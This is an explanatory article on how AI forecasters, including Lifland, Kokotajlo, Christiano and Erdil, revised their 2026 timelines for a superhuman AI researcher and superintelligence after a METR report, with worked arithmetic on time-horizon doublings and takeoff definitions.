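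He had cut his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4, and the horizon that AI would need for this job from three years to one. Suppose AI needed ten more doublings to reach the old target, which would take 55 months at the old rate. Reaching a target a third as long would take only about 8.4 doublings, or 34 months at the new rate. In this example, the two changed assumptions together bring the date forward by nearly two years.

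In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast dates only slightly earlier. They noted that people disagree strongly about whether time horizons will keep growing at an increasing rate, which can lead to vastly different predictions. As an alternative, they began to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

The largest change came after METR's November report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the report to mean that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. Unless people deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's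 best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

Several forecasting methods give early dates for a superhuman researcher. A straight-line extrapolation of recent progress, which assumes no further acceleration, gives July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the model's settings. An exponential curve fitted to staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. An early arrival therefore wouldn't refute gradual progress, because a straight line can produce one.

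Their full model gives an even earlier median date, February 2027, when they keep only the simulated histories that match the 1.7 figure. But fewer than one in 25 of the histories in Kokotajlo's version had progressed that fast by November, so this step keeps only unusually fast ones, which are the wrong ones if METR's estimate is too high. The date also moves later when the researchers require their simulations to match a smaller, 1.2-times speed-up in May. Lifland and colleagues are still trying to work out why their model failed to predict the speed-up.

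Christiano's change is more surprising because he has long defended continuous progress. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He recently joined the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, but was speaking for himself. In the lectures *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says much faster progress is likely within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has automated mathematics.

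Paul Christiano hasn't necessarily given up on continuity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that Christiano describes much the same world as he did in 2016, except for the timing.

His new forecast raises a problem for his old definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If output grows by 3% a year for three years, it has to grow by 83% in the fourth to double over the whole period. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and doubled output during 2028, that would therefore count as a fast takeoff, however smooth the research had been. If the economy took several years to respond, the same research could count as a slow takeoff.

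These forecasters follow one another's work, and METR's report influenced many of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters. Mother Jones describes the people who worry most about such risks as a small world. It also reports that OpenAI released richer data than METR could publish about Anthropic and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. Mowshowitz thinks that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is possible but less likely than not, and that some people are overreacting.

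Another pair of forecasts will be easier to check. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who helped measure returns to research in chess programs, how likely there was to be an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%. If it happens, the result will favour Kokotajlo's forecast by at least 2.5 to 1, and if it doesn't, Erdil's by at least 1.6 to 1.

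Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI can do both, the result will hardly favour either forecaster, because a superintelligence could do them too. If it can do neither, Erdil will have been too optimistic about two skills, but Kokotajlo will have been wrong about nearly everything he expected for the year.
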